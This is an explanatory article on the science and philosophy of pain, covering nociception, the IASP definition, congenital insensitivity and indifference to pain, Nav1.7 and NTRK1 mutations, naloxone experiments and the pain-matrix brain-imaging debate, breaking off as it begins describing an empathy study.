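# Is pain the same for everyone? People who cannot feel pain, do not mind it, or enjoy it

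## Nerve signals, pain and unpleasantness

Pain is the experience people usually have when something injures the body or is about to. It has a location and a strength, it feels bad, and it makes people want to get away from its cause. It also helps keep them alive. Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin (2003) note in *Congenital insensitivity to pain* that people who cannot feel pain often die in childhood because they fail to notice injuries and illnesses.

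A few people have never felt pain, some report pain after brain damage but do not mind it, and others seek pain out and enjoy it. Most people nonetheless assume that injury hurts and that hurting is bad, for everyone and always. Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk (2018), in *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, call the experience of pain after acute tissue injury "probably universal". How far the exceptions count against the common assumption depends on what "pain" means, and the word covers several things that nearly always occur together.

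### A hand on a hot pan

When someone touches a hot pan, the heat excites nociceptors, sensory nerve cells that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage tissue, called noxious stimuli. Nociception is the process by which the nervous system detects these stimuli and transmits signals about them, whether or not the person feels anything.

Two kinds of nerve fibre carry most pain signals. A-delta fibres have a thin insulating sheath and conduct at about 15 metres per second. C fibres have no sheath and conduct at about 1 metre per second, according to *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*. A signal from the hand travels about 80 centimetres to the spinal cord, which takes about a twentieth of a second in A-delta fibres and about 0.8 seconds in C fibres. The person therefore feels a pricking "first pain" and then a burning "second pain".

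The two-fibre account is a simplification. *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans* (Thorell, Mahns and colleagues, 2024) notes that human skin also contains nociceptors as fast as the A-beta fibres that carry touch. C-fibre activity alone may not cause pain. *"First pain" in humans* reports that when a single brief pulse of heat excites C fibres without A-delta activity, people rate the sensation below the threshold of pain. This is probably because C-fibre signals have to add up over time and over an area of skin before they hurt.

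In the spinal cord, the signal reaches a region called the dorsal horn. From there, a reflex circuit pulls the hand back. Casey (1969), in *Toward a Neurophysiology of Pain*, notes that such reflexes survive in animals whose spinal cord has been disconnected from the brain, so a jerk of the hand is poor evidence that a person feels anything. Other cells in the dorsal horn, some excitatory and some inhibitory, control how much of the signal travels up to the brain. Fibres running down from the brainstem can raise or lower that amount. Van Strien and Hollmann (2025), in *Pain Perception and Modulation*, write that these fibres play a key role in placebo effects, the action of opioid drugs and the dulling of pain under stress.

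The signals that get through travel up several tracts to the brainstem and to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that filters sensory signals and passes them to the cortex. In the textbook account, two main routes lead from there. The lateral route runs to the somatosensory cortex and supports judgements of the stimulus's location, strength and quality. The medial route runs to the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula and supports the emotional response. Van Strien and Hollmann consider this account too neat because the routes interconnect heavily and pain often persists after large lesions. They also reject the older idea of a "pain matrix", a brain network dedicated to pain, and this dispute matters for interpreting brain scans.

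In brain recordings, an early wave appears about 160 milliseconds after a laser pulse to the back of the hand, and a much larger one appears between 200 and 350 milliseconds. The larger wave looks much like the brain's response to any sudden event, such as a loud noise, so even a strong brain response to a noxious stimulus is not a measure of pain.

Touching the pan sets off four things: a signal in the nerves, a sensation, unpleasantness and an urge to escape. The sensation is a burn of a certain strength on the fingertips, which researchers call the sensory component of pain. The unpleasantness is how bad the burn feels, also known as the affective component. The urge to escape goes beyond the reflex because it continues after contact ends, so the person goes to the cold tap and keeps away from the stove.

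The last two are the hardest to separate, and many researchers have not tried to. They have long used a single term, "motivational-affective", for both. Casey and Lorenz, in *The Determinants of Pain Revisited*, concede that this term created conceptual problems for research. Some theories hold that unpleasantness consists in the urge, but that needs an argument, and using one term for both assumes it.

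### The sensory and affective components

In the first half of the twentieth century, most physiologists treated pain as a sensation like any other, with its own fibres, pathway and centre in the brain. They regarded dislike of the sensation as a reaction that came afterwards. In *The introduction and current status of the multidimensional model of pain neurobiology*, Casey (2023) recalls a 1966 symposium on the skin senses in Florida, attended by 45 researchers, where none of the studies of pain treated its emotional side as a critical variable.

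The psychologist Ronald Melzack and Casey proposed the alternative in a chapter of that symposium's proceedings, published in 1968. In their model, pain has a sensory-discriminative dimension and a motivational-affective one, served by different but interacting brain systems. Melzack's later summary in The Psychologist adds a third dimension, which he called cognitive-evaluative and which covers memory, attention, anxiety and the meaning of the situation.

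Casey's 1969 paper describes some patients with frontal lobe operations or damage to the medial thalamus who could still tell that a pinprick was sharp, say where it was and judge which of two was stronger, but who lacked the negative feeling and the strong drive to avoid it. The paper also discusses Pavlov's experiments with dogs. When food regularly followed a noxious stimulus to one limb, the dogs stopped showing pain responses to stimulation of that limb, but they still responded with pain when the same stimulus was applied to other limbs. Casey inferred that information about the location of the stimulus must reach the brain early enough to alter the slower signals still on their way up. He concluded that each of the processes behind pain is necessary for normal pain, but none is sufficient alone.

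The dogs are weaker evidence than the patients, who could at least describe what they felt. A dog that stops struggling may no longer find the pain unpleasant, or may only have stopped showing it.

Nagasako and colleagues recount the opposite case, reported in 1999 by Ploner and co-workers, of a man who felt unpleasantness with hardly any of the sensation. He had damage to the somatosensory areas serving his left hand, and heat well above the level that hurt his right hand produced no pain in the left. Offered a list of words for painful and painless heat, he accepted none of them, and he could place the feeling only "between fingertips and shoulder". He still called it "clearly unpleasant" and wanted to avoid it. Together with the patients who had the sensation without the unpleasantness, his case makes it hard to argue that unpleasantness is just a stronger form of the sensation. Such separations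 are rare, though, and Casey held in 2023 that the two mechanisms normally operate together so completely that a person cannot tell them apart.

### A definition with unpleasantness built in

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main scientific body in the field, revised its definition of pain in 2020 to "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". By this definition, an experience must be unpleasant to count as pain. In a note to the previous definition, from 1979, the IASP stated that pain is always unpleasant, and that an experience that resembles pain but is not unpleasant, such as pricking, should not be called pain.

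*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) explains why the definition still calls pain "unpleasant". The task force first proposed to replace the word with "aversive", which seemed to suit animals better, and put the draft out for comment. Of the 808 people who replied, 41.7% were satisfied and 41.5% dissatisfied. Some objected that "aversive" was obscure and hard to translate. Others observed that some people, such as athletes, do not always avoid pain. The task force accepted that "aversive" implies a change in motivation while "unpleasant" implies only a negative feeling, and it returned to the simpler word, so the definition in effect does not require an urge to escape.

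The definition implies that a patient who says "it is pain, but it doesn't bother me" is misusing the word. Yet according to a note attached to the same definition, a person's report of an experience as pain should be respected. The philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea had suggested a looser wording to the task force, on which pain resembles the experience that tissue damage typically causes and is "easily regarded by the experiencing subject as undesirable". That would leave some room for people who do not regard their pain as undesirable.

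A patient can show whether the sensory component of pain ever occurs without the unpleasantness, but cannot refute a definition of pain. Whether the two ever occur separately is the same question however the word "pain" is used.

### Insensitivity and indifference

Since the 1930s, doctors have described people who seem not to feel pain, using various names for the condition. Nagasako and colleagues sort these people into two groups. People with congenital insensitivity to pain do not perceive it, and their ability to tell the type, strength and quality of a painful stimulus is severely impaired. People with congenital indifference to pain do perceive the stimulus, but they show little or no aversion to it and may not withdraw, even when they feel a hot pan burning their hand.

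As tests have improved, some people once described as indifferent to pain have been reclassified as insensitive to it. *Not 'indifference to pain' but varieties of hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy* (Dyck, Mellinger and colleagues, 1983) describes three children, one of whom fitted the older descriptions of indifference, and concludes that all three had a nerve disease. OMIM's *Indifference to Pain, Congenital, Autosomal Recessive*, an entry in a catalogue of human genetic conditions, records a 2006 proposal by Cox and colleagues that some other "indifferent" people are in fact insensitive. Their nerves can look healthy under a microscope but carry no pain signals, because of a fault in an ion channel, one of the pores through which nerve cells generate signals.

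A few cases have held up better. *Dominantly transmitted congenital indifference to pain* (Landrieu, Said and Allaire, 1990) describes two members of one family whose nerve biopsies and electrical tests were normal. One, a girl of five, had suffered painless fractures. She grimaced and pulled away from a pinprick or hot water, which is good evidence that the signal reached her, but she was indifferent when the stimulus was prolonged or repeated. She seems to have felt the stimulus and found it at least briefly unpleasant, but to have lacked whatever normally makes a child refuse to go through it again. Her case therefore does not fit the usual description of indifference as sensation without emotion.

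### Neither necessary nor sufficient?

Pain scientists often say that nociception is neither sufficient nor necessary for pain. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain* points out that instruments can still record nociceptive activity in the brain under general anaesthesia, although the patient feels no pain. Casey also cites the observation that soldiers wounded in battle felt less pain, or needed less medication, than civilians with similar injuries.

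Pain can also occur without nociception. The standard evidence is phantom pain, which is felt in an amputated limb, and the pain that sometimes follows damage to the thalamus. *Disorders of Consciousness* gives both examples. Thalamic pain is the clearer one, because no signal from the body's tissues causes it. Phantom pain is less clear because anaesthetic injected into the stump sometimes relieves it, so signals from the cut nerves may contribute.

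Congenital insensitivity to pain directly tests whether pain requires nociception. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) defines the condition as an inability to perceive pain, an absence of nociception, from birth. If pain did not require nociception, some of these people should have pain from other causes. In IASP's *What about congenital insensitivity to pain?*, a reader puts this objection to the pain scientist Lorimer Moseley, who largely concedes it. He says that the condition comes "very very close" to proving that nociception is necessary, and claims only that it is no longer necessary once a person has learnt pain in very early development. People born without a limb who report phantom pain in it do not necessarily contradict this, because they could have learnt pain through the rest of the body.

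The retreat seems right, and it shows that "necessary" had two meanings. Nociception may well be necessary for a person to become able to feel pain, even though it is not necessary for each episode. This could be because people learn to feel pain, but the same facts would fit if early nociceptor activity were needed simply to build the pathways. Moseley admits that the decisive experiment, training a newborn without nociception to feel pain in response to some other cue, would be unethical.

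Some people with the condition have told Moseley about vague bodily feelings that they describe as "yuck" or "weird in a bad way". These are anecdotes, but they hint that a person who feels no pain may still feel other kinds of bodily unpleasantness. Moseley also dislikes the condition's name, because he thinks nobody can be insensitive to something they never have. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: A Misnomer* (2019) proposes "congenital nociceptor deficiency" instead, though the old name is still the usual one.

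### Four claims inside "pain is universal"

The everyday assumption can now be split into four claims, which can fail separately.

1. Every human can feel pain.
2. The same noxious signal always produces pain.
3. Whatever is felt as pain is unpleasant.
4. Pain signals mark what is bad for any mind that has a welfare, that is, any mind whose life can go better or worse for it.

The claim that every human can feel pain concerns physical pain only. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports that people with several genetic forms of congenital insensitivity to pain still feel emotional pain, so a person's grief doesn't show that they can feel physical pain. The claim that the same nerve signal always produces pain is false if anaesthetised patients count, and is more interesting when limited to two people who are awake and whose nerves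 deliver the same signal. The claim that pain is always unpleasant is true by definition under the IASP's wording, and can be tested only if "pain" is taken to mean the sensory component.

The claim about welfare differs from the others because "mark" is ambiguous. A pain signal might indicate damage, which is bad for the body whether or not anyone feels it. A burn, for example, harms a person with congenital insensitivity to pain as much as anyone else. Or the signal might indicate an experience that is bad in itself. Someone who gets the signal without the bad experience is evidence against only the second reading. The claim also applies to animals and artificial systems, if any of them have a welfare, so it would not follow from three true claims about people.

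Each of these claims is universal, so one well-described exception is enough to refute it, although that exception cannot by itself show how pain normally works. Nagasako and colleagues describe a woman, reported by Davis and co-workers in 1998, who had never felt pain although her nerve biopsy was normal. An autopsy at 62 found more scarring in her thalamus than in those of healthy people her age or of a comparison patient with Alzheimer's disease. The scarring may not explain her lack of pain, because she had Alzheimer's disease herself, as well as spasticity and trouble walking, and an autopsy cannot show whether the scars were there in childhood. Her doctors also wrote before anyone had linked painlessness to ion-channel faults that a biopsy misses. Whatever the cause, she is a counterexample to the claim that every human can feel pain.

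## People born unable to feel pain

A ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan was well known to the local medical service for his street theatre. He put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals without feeling pain. He died at about 14, after jumping off the roof of a house, before Cox, Reimann and colleagues could examine him. They went on to study six children with similar histories, aged 4 to 14, from three families in the same region and clan (*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, 2006).

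None of the six had ever felt pain in any part of the body, and they had shown no sign of it even as babies. They could feel touch, tickling, pressure and the position of their limbs, and they could tell hot food from cold. The examiners drew blood, squeezed their Achilles tendons and pressed a thumbnail hard into their fingertips. The children felt all of this but did not describe any of it as painful or unpleasant. The older ones had worked out which events are supposed to hurt and acted as if in pain after football tackles, so a convincing display of pain is weak evidence that someone feels it.

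The team had first diagnosed the families with indifference to pain, because nerve tests and biopsies in two of the children were normal. But people who are indifferent to pain feel it without minding it, whereas these children noticed the pressure of the thumbnail and felt no pain.

Their parents and other siblings felt pain normally, which fits a condition that requires two faulty copies of a gene. In each family the parents were related, so the team looked for a stretch of DNA where the affected children had inherited the same version from both parents. They found one on chromosome 2 containing about 50 genes, including SCN9A, the gene for the main part of a sodium channel called Nav1.7. Each family had a different SCN9A mutation, and all three mutations cut the protein short. Cultured kidney cells given the normal gene carried a current more than 100 times the background level, but with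 any of the three mutant genes the current was no higher than background. The team had no DNA from the boy who walked on coals, but his mother carried one copy of one of the mutations, so he probably had the same condition.

### What Nav1.7 does in a nociceptor

A nerve cell produces an electrical pulse by letting sodium ions in through channels in its outer membrane. In a nociceptor, heat or strong pressure opens receptor proteins in the nerve ending, letting in a small current that slowly raises the voltage across the membrane. Many sodium channels shut off during a slow rise, but Nav1.7 takes longer to do so. It opens before the voltage reaches the level at which the cell fires, and the sodium it lets in helps raise the voltage to that level. Other channels, chiefly Nav1.8, then supply much of the current for the pulse. The pulse runs along the fibre to the dorsal horn of the spinal cord,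 where the fibre releases glutamate, a chemical that excites the next cell.

McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, tested part of this sequence in human cells. They turned skin cells from two people with SCN9A mutations into stem cells, then grew nociceptors from them. These nociceptors needed about 149 picoamps of current to fire, compared with about 102 for nociceptors from healthy donors. After the team repaired one copy of the gene in one patient's cells, those cells needed about 97. Cells without Nav1.7 had the most difficulty firing when the current rose slowly, as it does when a real stimulus excites a nerve ending. A strong enough current could still make them fire, so losing the channel does not disable a nociceptor completely.

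Overactive forms of the same channel, Nav1.7, have the opposite effect. *Co‐Occurrence of SCN9A and PRRT2 Variants in a Patient* lists three painful disorders that they cause. One is primary erythromelalgia, in which warmth or exercise sets off burning pain and redness, mostly in the feet. Another is paroxysmal extreme pain disorder, which causes attacks of severe pain in the rectum, eyes or jaw. *Paroxysmal extreme pain disorder in family* (Stępień, Sałacińska and colleagues, 2020) describes a Polish family in which the attacks began in infancy or soon after birth. Changes to one gene can leave a person with no pain at all or with extreme pain from mild warmth, which is strong evidence that Nav1.7 helps set how much pain a stimulus produces.

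People without working Nav1.7 can still feel touch. The usual explanation is that the thick nerve fibres that carry touch signals can use other sodium channels. McDermott and colleagues cite a rodent study in which only about 15% of the larger nerve cells with insulated fibres contained detectable Nav1.7. Later measurements of gene activity suggest that nearly all types of sensory nerve cell make the channel, including touch cells, which may be able to work without it.

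Lacking Nav1.7 also impairs some other senses. People without it cannot smell, because the nerve cells that run from the nose to the brain have no other sodium channel at their endings. The three adults whom McDermott and colleagues examined were also less sensitive than normal to warmth and, to a smaller degree, to cooling. Histamine normally causes itching, but they felt none when the team drove it into their skin.

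### Where the signal stops

Researchers agree that people without Nav1.7 feel no pain because too little of the signal reaches the brain, but they disagree about where it stops. On one account, the nociceptors are missing or silent, so almost no signal leaves the skin. On the other, the nociceptors fire more or less normally but fail to pass the signal on in the spinal cord, partly because the body's own opioids suppress it.

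The best evidence for the first account comes from the same three adults, two men and a woman aged 31 to 44. McDermott and colleagues put fine electrodes into a nerve in the lower leg and recorded from single fibres, a method called microneurography. They identified 38 of the slow C fibres. In healthy people, about 60% of the C fibres in this nerve are nociceptors, so the team could have expected about 23, but they found none. All 38 were temperature fibres, light-touch fibres or autonomic fibres, which carry signals out to the skin.

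These recordings would have missed silent nociceptors, so the team also took small samples of skin. Two of the three people had no nerve fibres in the outer layer of skin on the lower leg, and the third had fewer than almost any healthy person of the same age. Samples from the thigh showed the same loss, which suggests that old injuries to the lower leg were not the cause. Histamine and mustard oil still produced a red flare around the spot where they were applied, which happens only if nerve endings fire and release chemicals locally. Some nociceptors deeper in the skin apparently still worked over short distances but could not send a pulse up the leg.

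Once SCN9A was known, companies developed drugs to block Nav1.7, but most relieved pain only weakly. The second account tries to explain why. Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, looked for an effect of losing the gene that the drugs do not reproduce. In mice whose sensory nerve cells lacked Nav1.7, the cells made more enkephalin, one of the body's natural opioids, and the amount in the dorsal horn more than doubled. When the team gave these mice naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, their responses to heat and pressure returned almost to normal. The same dose had no effect on ordinary mice.

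The team also tested a 39-year-old woman with no working Nav1.7 and three healthy people of about her age. Each received infusions of saline and naloxone in random order, and the tester did not know which was which. A laser delivered ten very brief pulses of heat to the forearm, and the participants said whether they had noticed anything. The woman noticed none of the pulses before the infusions or with saline, but noticed 80% of them with naloxone. Naloxone also raised her ratings of 25-second spells of heat. The drug made no difference to the healthy participants.

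UCLB's *UCL research reveals the secret to a painless life* (2015), a press release from the university's technology company, said this was the first time in her life that she had felt pain, but the laser tests do not quite establish that. In the first, she only had to say whether she noticed a stimulus. The scale in the second ran from "no sensation" to the worst pain imaginable, so a middling score might mean mild pain or just strong heat. Better evidence is that, while on the drug, she mentioned a general pain in a leg that she had fractured several times. Minett and colleagues did not report how unpleasant any of this was. Dalton Daily Citizen's *How a woman who never felt pain helped researchers* quotes what the senior scientist, John Wood, told New Scientist: "I think she quite enjoyed the experiment." The Independent's *Woman feels pain for the first time aged 39* reported that she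 "quite enjoyed" the mildly painful heat itself, which would make her a remarkable case, but she may have enjoyed only taking part.

Wood's group followed this up in *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* (MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues, 2021). They watched sensory nerve cells respond in live, anaesthetised mice. Of the cells that responded to any noxious stimulus, 45% responded to heat in normal mice, against 48% and 34% in two strains without Nav1.7. Fewer cells responded to a hard pinch in the mice without Nav1.7, but overall their nociceptors were still clearly active. The difference appeared at the next step, the release of glutamate in the spinal cord. In slices of spinal cord, fibres without Nav1.7 needed about three times as much current to release it, and naloxone brought the figure back to normal. Naloxone injected around the spinal cord of live mice reversed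 about three quarters of their insensitivity to heat, while a form of the drug that cannot enter the brain or spinal cord had no effect.

The same paper reports tests on two men without working Nav1.7 and one healthy man. Naloxone made one of the two men without Nav1.7 clearly more sensitive to heat and had no visible effect on the other. Counting the woman, it has worked in two of the three people with the condition.

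MacDonald and colleagues question the evidence that nociceptors are missing. They argue that losing C fibres would not explain why people feel no pain at all, because not all nociceptors are C fibres. They also cite a case report of a child who felt no pain but had normal nerve fibres in the skin. McDermott and colleagues, however, cite a report of a two-year-old girl with the condition who had already lost most of the nerve fibres in her skin. They also found that naloxone did not restore the excitability of human nociceptors without Nav1.7, and that these cells made hardly any of the raw material for enkephalin. They accept that tests on isolated cells cannot rule out an effect of opioids in the spinal cord.

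Deng, Dourado and colleagues (2023) reject the opioid account in a later mouse study, *Nav1.7 is essential for nociceptor action potentials in the mouse*. They found the extra enkephalin only in a class of light-touch cells and concluded that it played no part in the animals' painlessness. In their experiments, C fibres without Nav1.7 could not start a pulse. This directly contradicts MacDonald and colleagues, since both groups recorded from live mice. *Sodium channels Nav1.7, Nav1.8 and pain* (Iseppon, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Wood's group, instead proposes two distinct mechanisms. The timing of the channel's loss may matter. Mice that lack it from before birth owe much of their painlessness to opioids, whereas mice that lose it as adults also stop feeling pain but have less excitable sensory cells.

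In people, a failure in the nerves themselves looks more likely, because the recordings and skin samples came from patients, and because mice without Nav1.7 keep the skin fibres that these patients had lost. But nerve failure cannot fully explain the case of the woman who was given naloxone, because she could not have noticed the laser pulses unless some of her nociceptors still reached the spinal cord. Patients may differ in how many working fibres they have left, but McDermott and colleagues recorded from only three patients, and Wood's group gave naloxone to only three, which is too few to tell.

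On either account, the signal fails before it reaches the brain, and the sensation, the unpleasantness and the urge to escape are all absent. Studying these people therefore cannot show whether the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness can occur separately. Their condition does complicate the idea of a "pain signal", because if MacDonald and colleagues are right, nociceptors can respond strongly to a burn in an animal that hardly reacts to it.

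### Nociceptors that die before birth

In another form of congenital insensitivity to pain, the nociceptors do not survive long enough to send anything. It results from mutations in both copies of a gene called NTRK1. The gene codes for a receptor on the surface of developing nerve cells, which picks up nerve growth factor, a protein that the surrounding tissues release. Young nociceptors need this signal to stay alive, and without a working receptor they die during development. (Mutations in the gene for nerve growth factor itself can also impair pain, as in some Swedish families.)

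The nerve cells that switch on the sweat glands depend on the same receptor, so people with NTRK1 mutations cannot sweat. Doctors call the condition congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (absence of sweating). It causes repeated high fevers in infancy, and some children die of overheating. Many people with the condition also have an intellectual disability. The children Cox and colleagues studied, by contrast, sweated normally and had normal intelligence, and the two biopsies showed every type of nerve fibre. The histamine test also distinguishes the two conditions, since people without Nav1.7 get a red flare around the spot and people with NTRK1 mutations do not.

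"Unable to feel pain" can therefore mean different things. At least some people without Nav1.7 still have nociceptors, and naloxone can let part of the signal from them through. The drug could not do this for someone whose nociceptors died before birth.

### What painlessness costs

The injuries start when the first teeth come in. All six of the Pakistani children had badly bitten their lips or tongues by about age four, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that their families discovered only later, because the child limped without pain or had stopped using a limb. Two had been scalded when young and felt no pain.

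*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: Novel SCN9A Missense and In-Frame Deletion Mutations* describes three Bedouin girls, sisters and half-sisters aged 15, 5 and 3, with similar histories. They had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth, and they had scars from burns and cuts. Infections had deformed their limbs, and they had lost toes. Swelling revealed that one girl had broken her shoulder. The injuries caused them little distress.

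The damage builds up with age because these people lack the pain that normally makes someone shift their weight, rest a sprain or stop walking on a broken ankle. All three adults in the study by McDermott and colleagues had Charcot joints, joints that break down after repeated unfelt injuries. Two had already had a joint replaced, one of them by the age of 31. None of the three felt pain from their internal organs, so they lack the usual warning of conditions such as appendicitis.

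It is unclear how much the condition shortens life. Many reports say that people with it often die young, as the boy in Pakistan did, but Cox and colleagues found no reported increase in early deaths in the three families they studied. The risk probably depends on the type. Overheating is a danger for children with NTRK1 mutations but not for those who lack Nav1.7, whose main risks are injury, infection and recklessness. Cox and colleagues suggest that the boy had never learnt to avoid serious risks because nothing he did had ever hurt.

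It is also unclear how many people have these conditions. Cox and colleagues wrote in 2006 that doctors had described only a handful of patients with a complete inability to feel pain since the early twentieth century, while The Independent reported that a handful of babies are born with the Nav1.7 type every year. Published estimates conflict, and any worldwide figure is close to a guess. Doctors have given the same patients' conditions different names, and the conditions are more common in families where relatives marry, so a count from one region is a poor guide to the number in another.

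One of the two men whom MacDonald and colleagues tested had a partial substitute for pain. As a teenager, he learnt to notice a tingling when something hot or sharp was injuring him, and he used it to avoid harm. In the laboratory, the tingling grew stronger as the temperature rose above 42°C, but he never found it unpleasant. So a person can detect a harmful stimulus through a feeling that isn't unpleasant, and can act on it. But he had to learn what the tingling meant and then decide to heed it. A toddler chewing her tongue can do neither, which may be why the worst mouth injuries come so early.

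### Can every human feel pain?

The first of the four claims, that every human can feel pain, is false if it means that everyone feels pain when injured. The six children are better evidence against it than the older cases, because their injuries, behaviour since infancy, examinations and genetics are all consistent with an inability to feel pain. They are unlikely to have been hiding pain, since a baby who bites off part of its tongue has no reason to hide it.

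Not everyone with SCN9A mutations is free of pain for life. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes a woman who felt no pain during childbirth or appendicitis but once had a tension headache, and her sister, who reported bowel pain and some other pain from adolescence onwards. These reports don't show that pain is the same for everyone.

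The claim is harder to dismiss if "can" means only that a person's brain would produce pain on receiving the right signals. If the woman who was given naloxone really had pain in her leg, her brain had this ability all along, even though she had gone 39 years without using it. That would also count against the idea that people have to learn pain in early childhood, unless weak signals had been reaching her brain since she was a baby. But one remark by one patient is weak evidence, and it doesn't extend to people with NTRK1 mutations, whose brains have never had input from working nociceptors.

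People born without working Nav1.7 can still suffer. They don't feel pain or itch, but they can feel fear and grief, which do not begin with a signal from a nociceptor. Someone who cannot feel a broken leg can still dread the operation and hate the months in plaster. By contrast, Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a different mutation, feels little pain and also little anxiety.

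## What remains in the brain of someone who has never felt pain

Someone without Nav1.7 may lack only the input for pain, and would feel pain as soon as a normal signal reached the brain. Or they may also lack the capacity to feel pain, because a brain that never receives this input may never develop that capacity. Only someone who lacks the capacity is a counterexample to the claim that every human can feel pain in the weaker sense of "can".

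Ramirez, Habib and colleagues (2014), in *Null mutation in SCN9A in which noxious stimuli can be detected*, describe a patient without working Nav1.7 who could detect noxious stimuli but felt no pain from them. He is probably the man who felt tingling when MacDonald and colleagues later tested him. The tingling grew with the heat, so some information about the heat's strength was reaching his brain. It may have travelled in fibres that do not normally cause pain, in which case his brain never received the input needed for pain. Or his nociceptors may have sent a weak signal that his brain did not turn into pain. Naloxone had no visible effect on this man. He rated 25-second spells of heat at 45–48°C as zero throughout, with and without the drug.

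MacDonald and colleagues cite two other relevant experiments. In one, directly stimulating the dorsal roots, the bundles of sensory fibres that enter the spinal cord, caused no pain in a person with congenital insensitivity. This stimulation bypasses the skin, so faulty nerve endings alone cannot explain the result, but the signal could still have failed at the next connection, inside the spinal cord. In the other, researchers injected rats with spinal fluid from a person with the condition. The rats responded less to heat, and naloxone blocked this effect, which suggests that the fluid contained opioids. Opioids act in the brain as well as the spinal cord, so a person might have the capacity for pain and a signal to trigger it, and still feel nothing because their own opioids suppress it.

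### Brain scans of two people who cannot feel pain

Painful stimuli usually activate much the same brain regions, including the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the thalamus. Researchers call these regions the pain matrix, and some have proposed using its activity to test painkillers or to check claims of pain in court. Critics think the regions respond to anything that grabs attention. According to Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, the neuroscientist André Mouraux and his colleagues found in 2011 that painful and painless stimuli caused similar activity in healthy people. But defenders of the pain matrix could answer that the supposedly painless stimuli might have hurt a little.

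Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tried to rule this out by testing people who cannot feel pain. They scanned a man and a woman with loss-of-function mutations in SCN9A and four healthy people of similar age, using functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. Each person received 24 one-second pricks on the back of the right hand. The tip was 0.2 millimetres wide and pressed into the skin with a force of 465 millinewtons, about the weight of 47 grams. The team also applied hot or cold stimuli but left out those results because head or body movement had spoiled the images.

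The participants rated how strong the sensation was and how painful it was, each from 0 to 10. The two groups felt the pricks about equally strongly, with average ratings of 4.6 for the pain-free pair and 4.4 for the controls. All four controls found the pricks painful, rating the pain 3.2 on average, while the pain-free pair felt no pain.

Salomons and colleagues then compared brain activity within a map of the pain matrix they built from 139 earlier pain studies. Both pain-free people had clear responses in these regions. The groups did not differ significantly across the whole map, or in the thalamus, the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex or the secondary somatosensory cortex, which responds to touch as well as pain. The researchers concluded that the activity reflects a response to a striking sensation and is not specific to pain.

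### What a scan of six people can show

Tor Wager, a neuroscientist who has developed brain-scan measures of pain, told Scientific American that the team had not isolated pain-related brain activity in the controls, and so could not say how much of that activity the pain-free pair lacked. He would have gradually strengthened the stimulus and compared how much brain activity rose in people who felt pain and in people who did not.

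Suppose a prick causes ten units of activity in the insula, nine because it is sudden and strong and one because it hurts. The controls would show ten units and the pain-free pair nine, and a small study would find no significant difference. The controls' pain was mild, so any activity specific to pain could well have been a small part of the total.

Wager accepts that the regions of the pain matrix do other things too, but he thinks certain patterns of activity within them are specific to pain. In 2013, his group reported different patterns for physical pain and for the pain of social rejection in similar regions. Salomons and colleagues compared the level of activity in each region, so their results do not count against this view. They also could not have tested it with their map, which marks regions that are often active in studies of pain, whether or not the same regions are active in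 studies of other things.

Christian Büchel, Stephan Geuter and Christian Sprenger criticized the study in the same journal later in 2016, and Salomons and colleagues replied in the same issue. Büchel's group has since defended the idea that part of the brain's response is specific to pain. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* (Horing, Sprenger and Büchel, 2019) locates such a response in a fold of cortex that contains the secondary somatosensory cortex. Salomons and colleagues had found almost identical activity there in the two groups, but they had used pricks. The data they left out included the heat data that might have allowed a direct comparison.

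The study was also small. With two people in one group and four in the other, the averages had to differ by about 2.4 standard deviations to be significant by the usual test. For the height of adult men, that is roughly 17 centimetres. The brains of people who cannot feel pain could therefore respond quite differently from other people's, and a study this small could miss it.

Two people are still enough to show that activity in the pain matrix does not prove that someone is in pain. Even one person with this activity would be enough if they really felt no pain, and the pair's reports and genetics both suggest that they felt none. Mouraux said he would have been more cautious if this had been the only evidence, but he found it convincing together with the earlier work.

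A lack of activity on a scan would not prove that someone is free of pain either. Salomons told Scientific American that using scans to rule out pain is their "most dangerous utility". *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who still felt the emotional side of pain after losing much of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala.

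The scans provide less evidence about the capacity for pain. If the pain matrix responds to any striking sensation, its activity in the pain-free pair shows that they noticed the pricks, which they had already said. If Wager is right that a particular pattern marks pain, researchers could look for the capacity by checking whether that pattern appears when a signal does get through, for example under naloxone.

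### Judging other people's pain

According to one theory of empathy, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it in their own brains. Someone who has never felt pain should then be bad at judging it in others. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested this on people with congenital insensitivity to pain and a control group. Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post about the study, reports that the twelve patients did not wince or pull away from long pinpricks, hard pressure, pinching, or temperatures of 0°C and 50°C. They had a hereditary disease of the small nerve fibres, so they did not necessarily lack Nav1.7.

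The participants rated how much various imagined events would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged pain from people's facial expressions. Finally, they watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from the horizontal bar, without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction.

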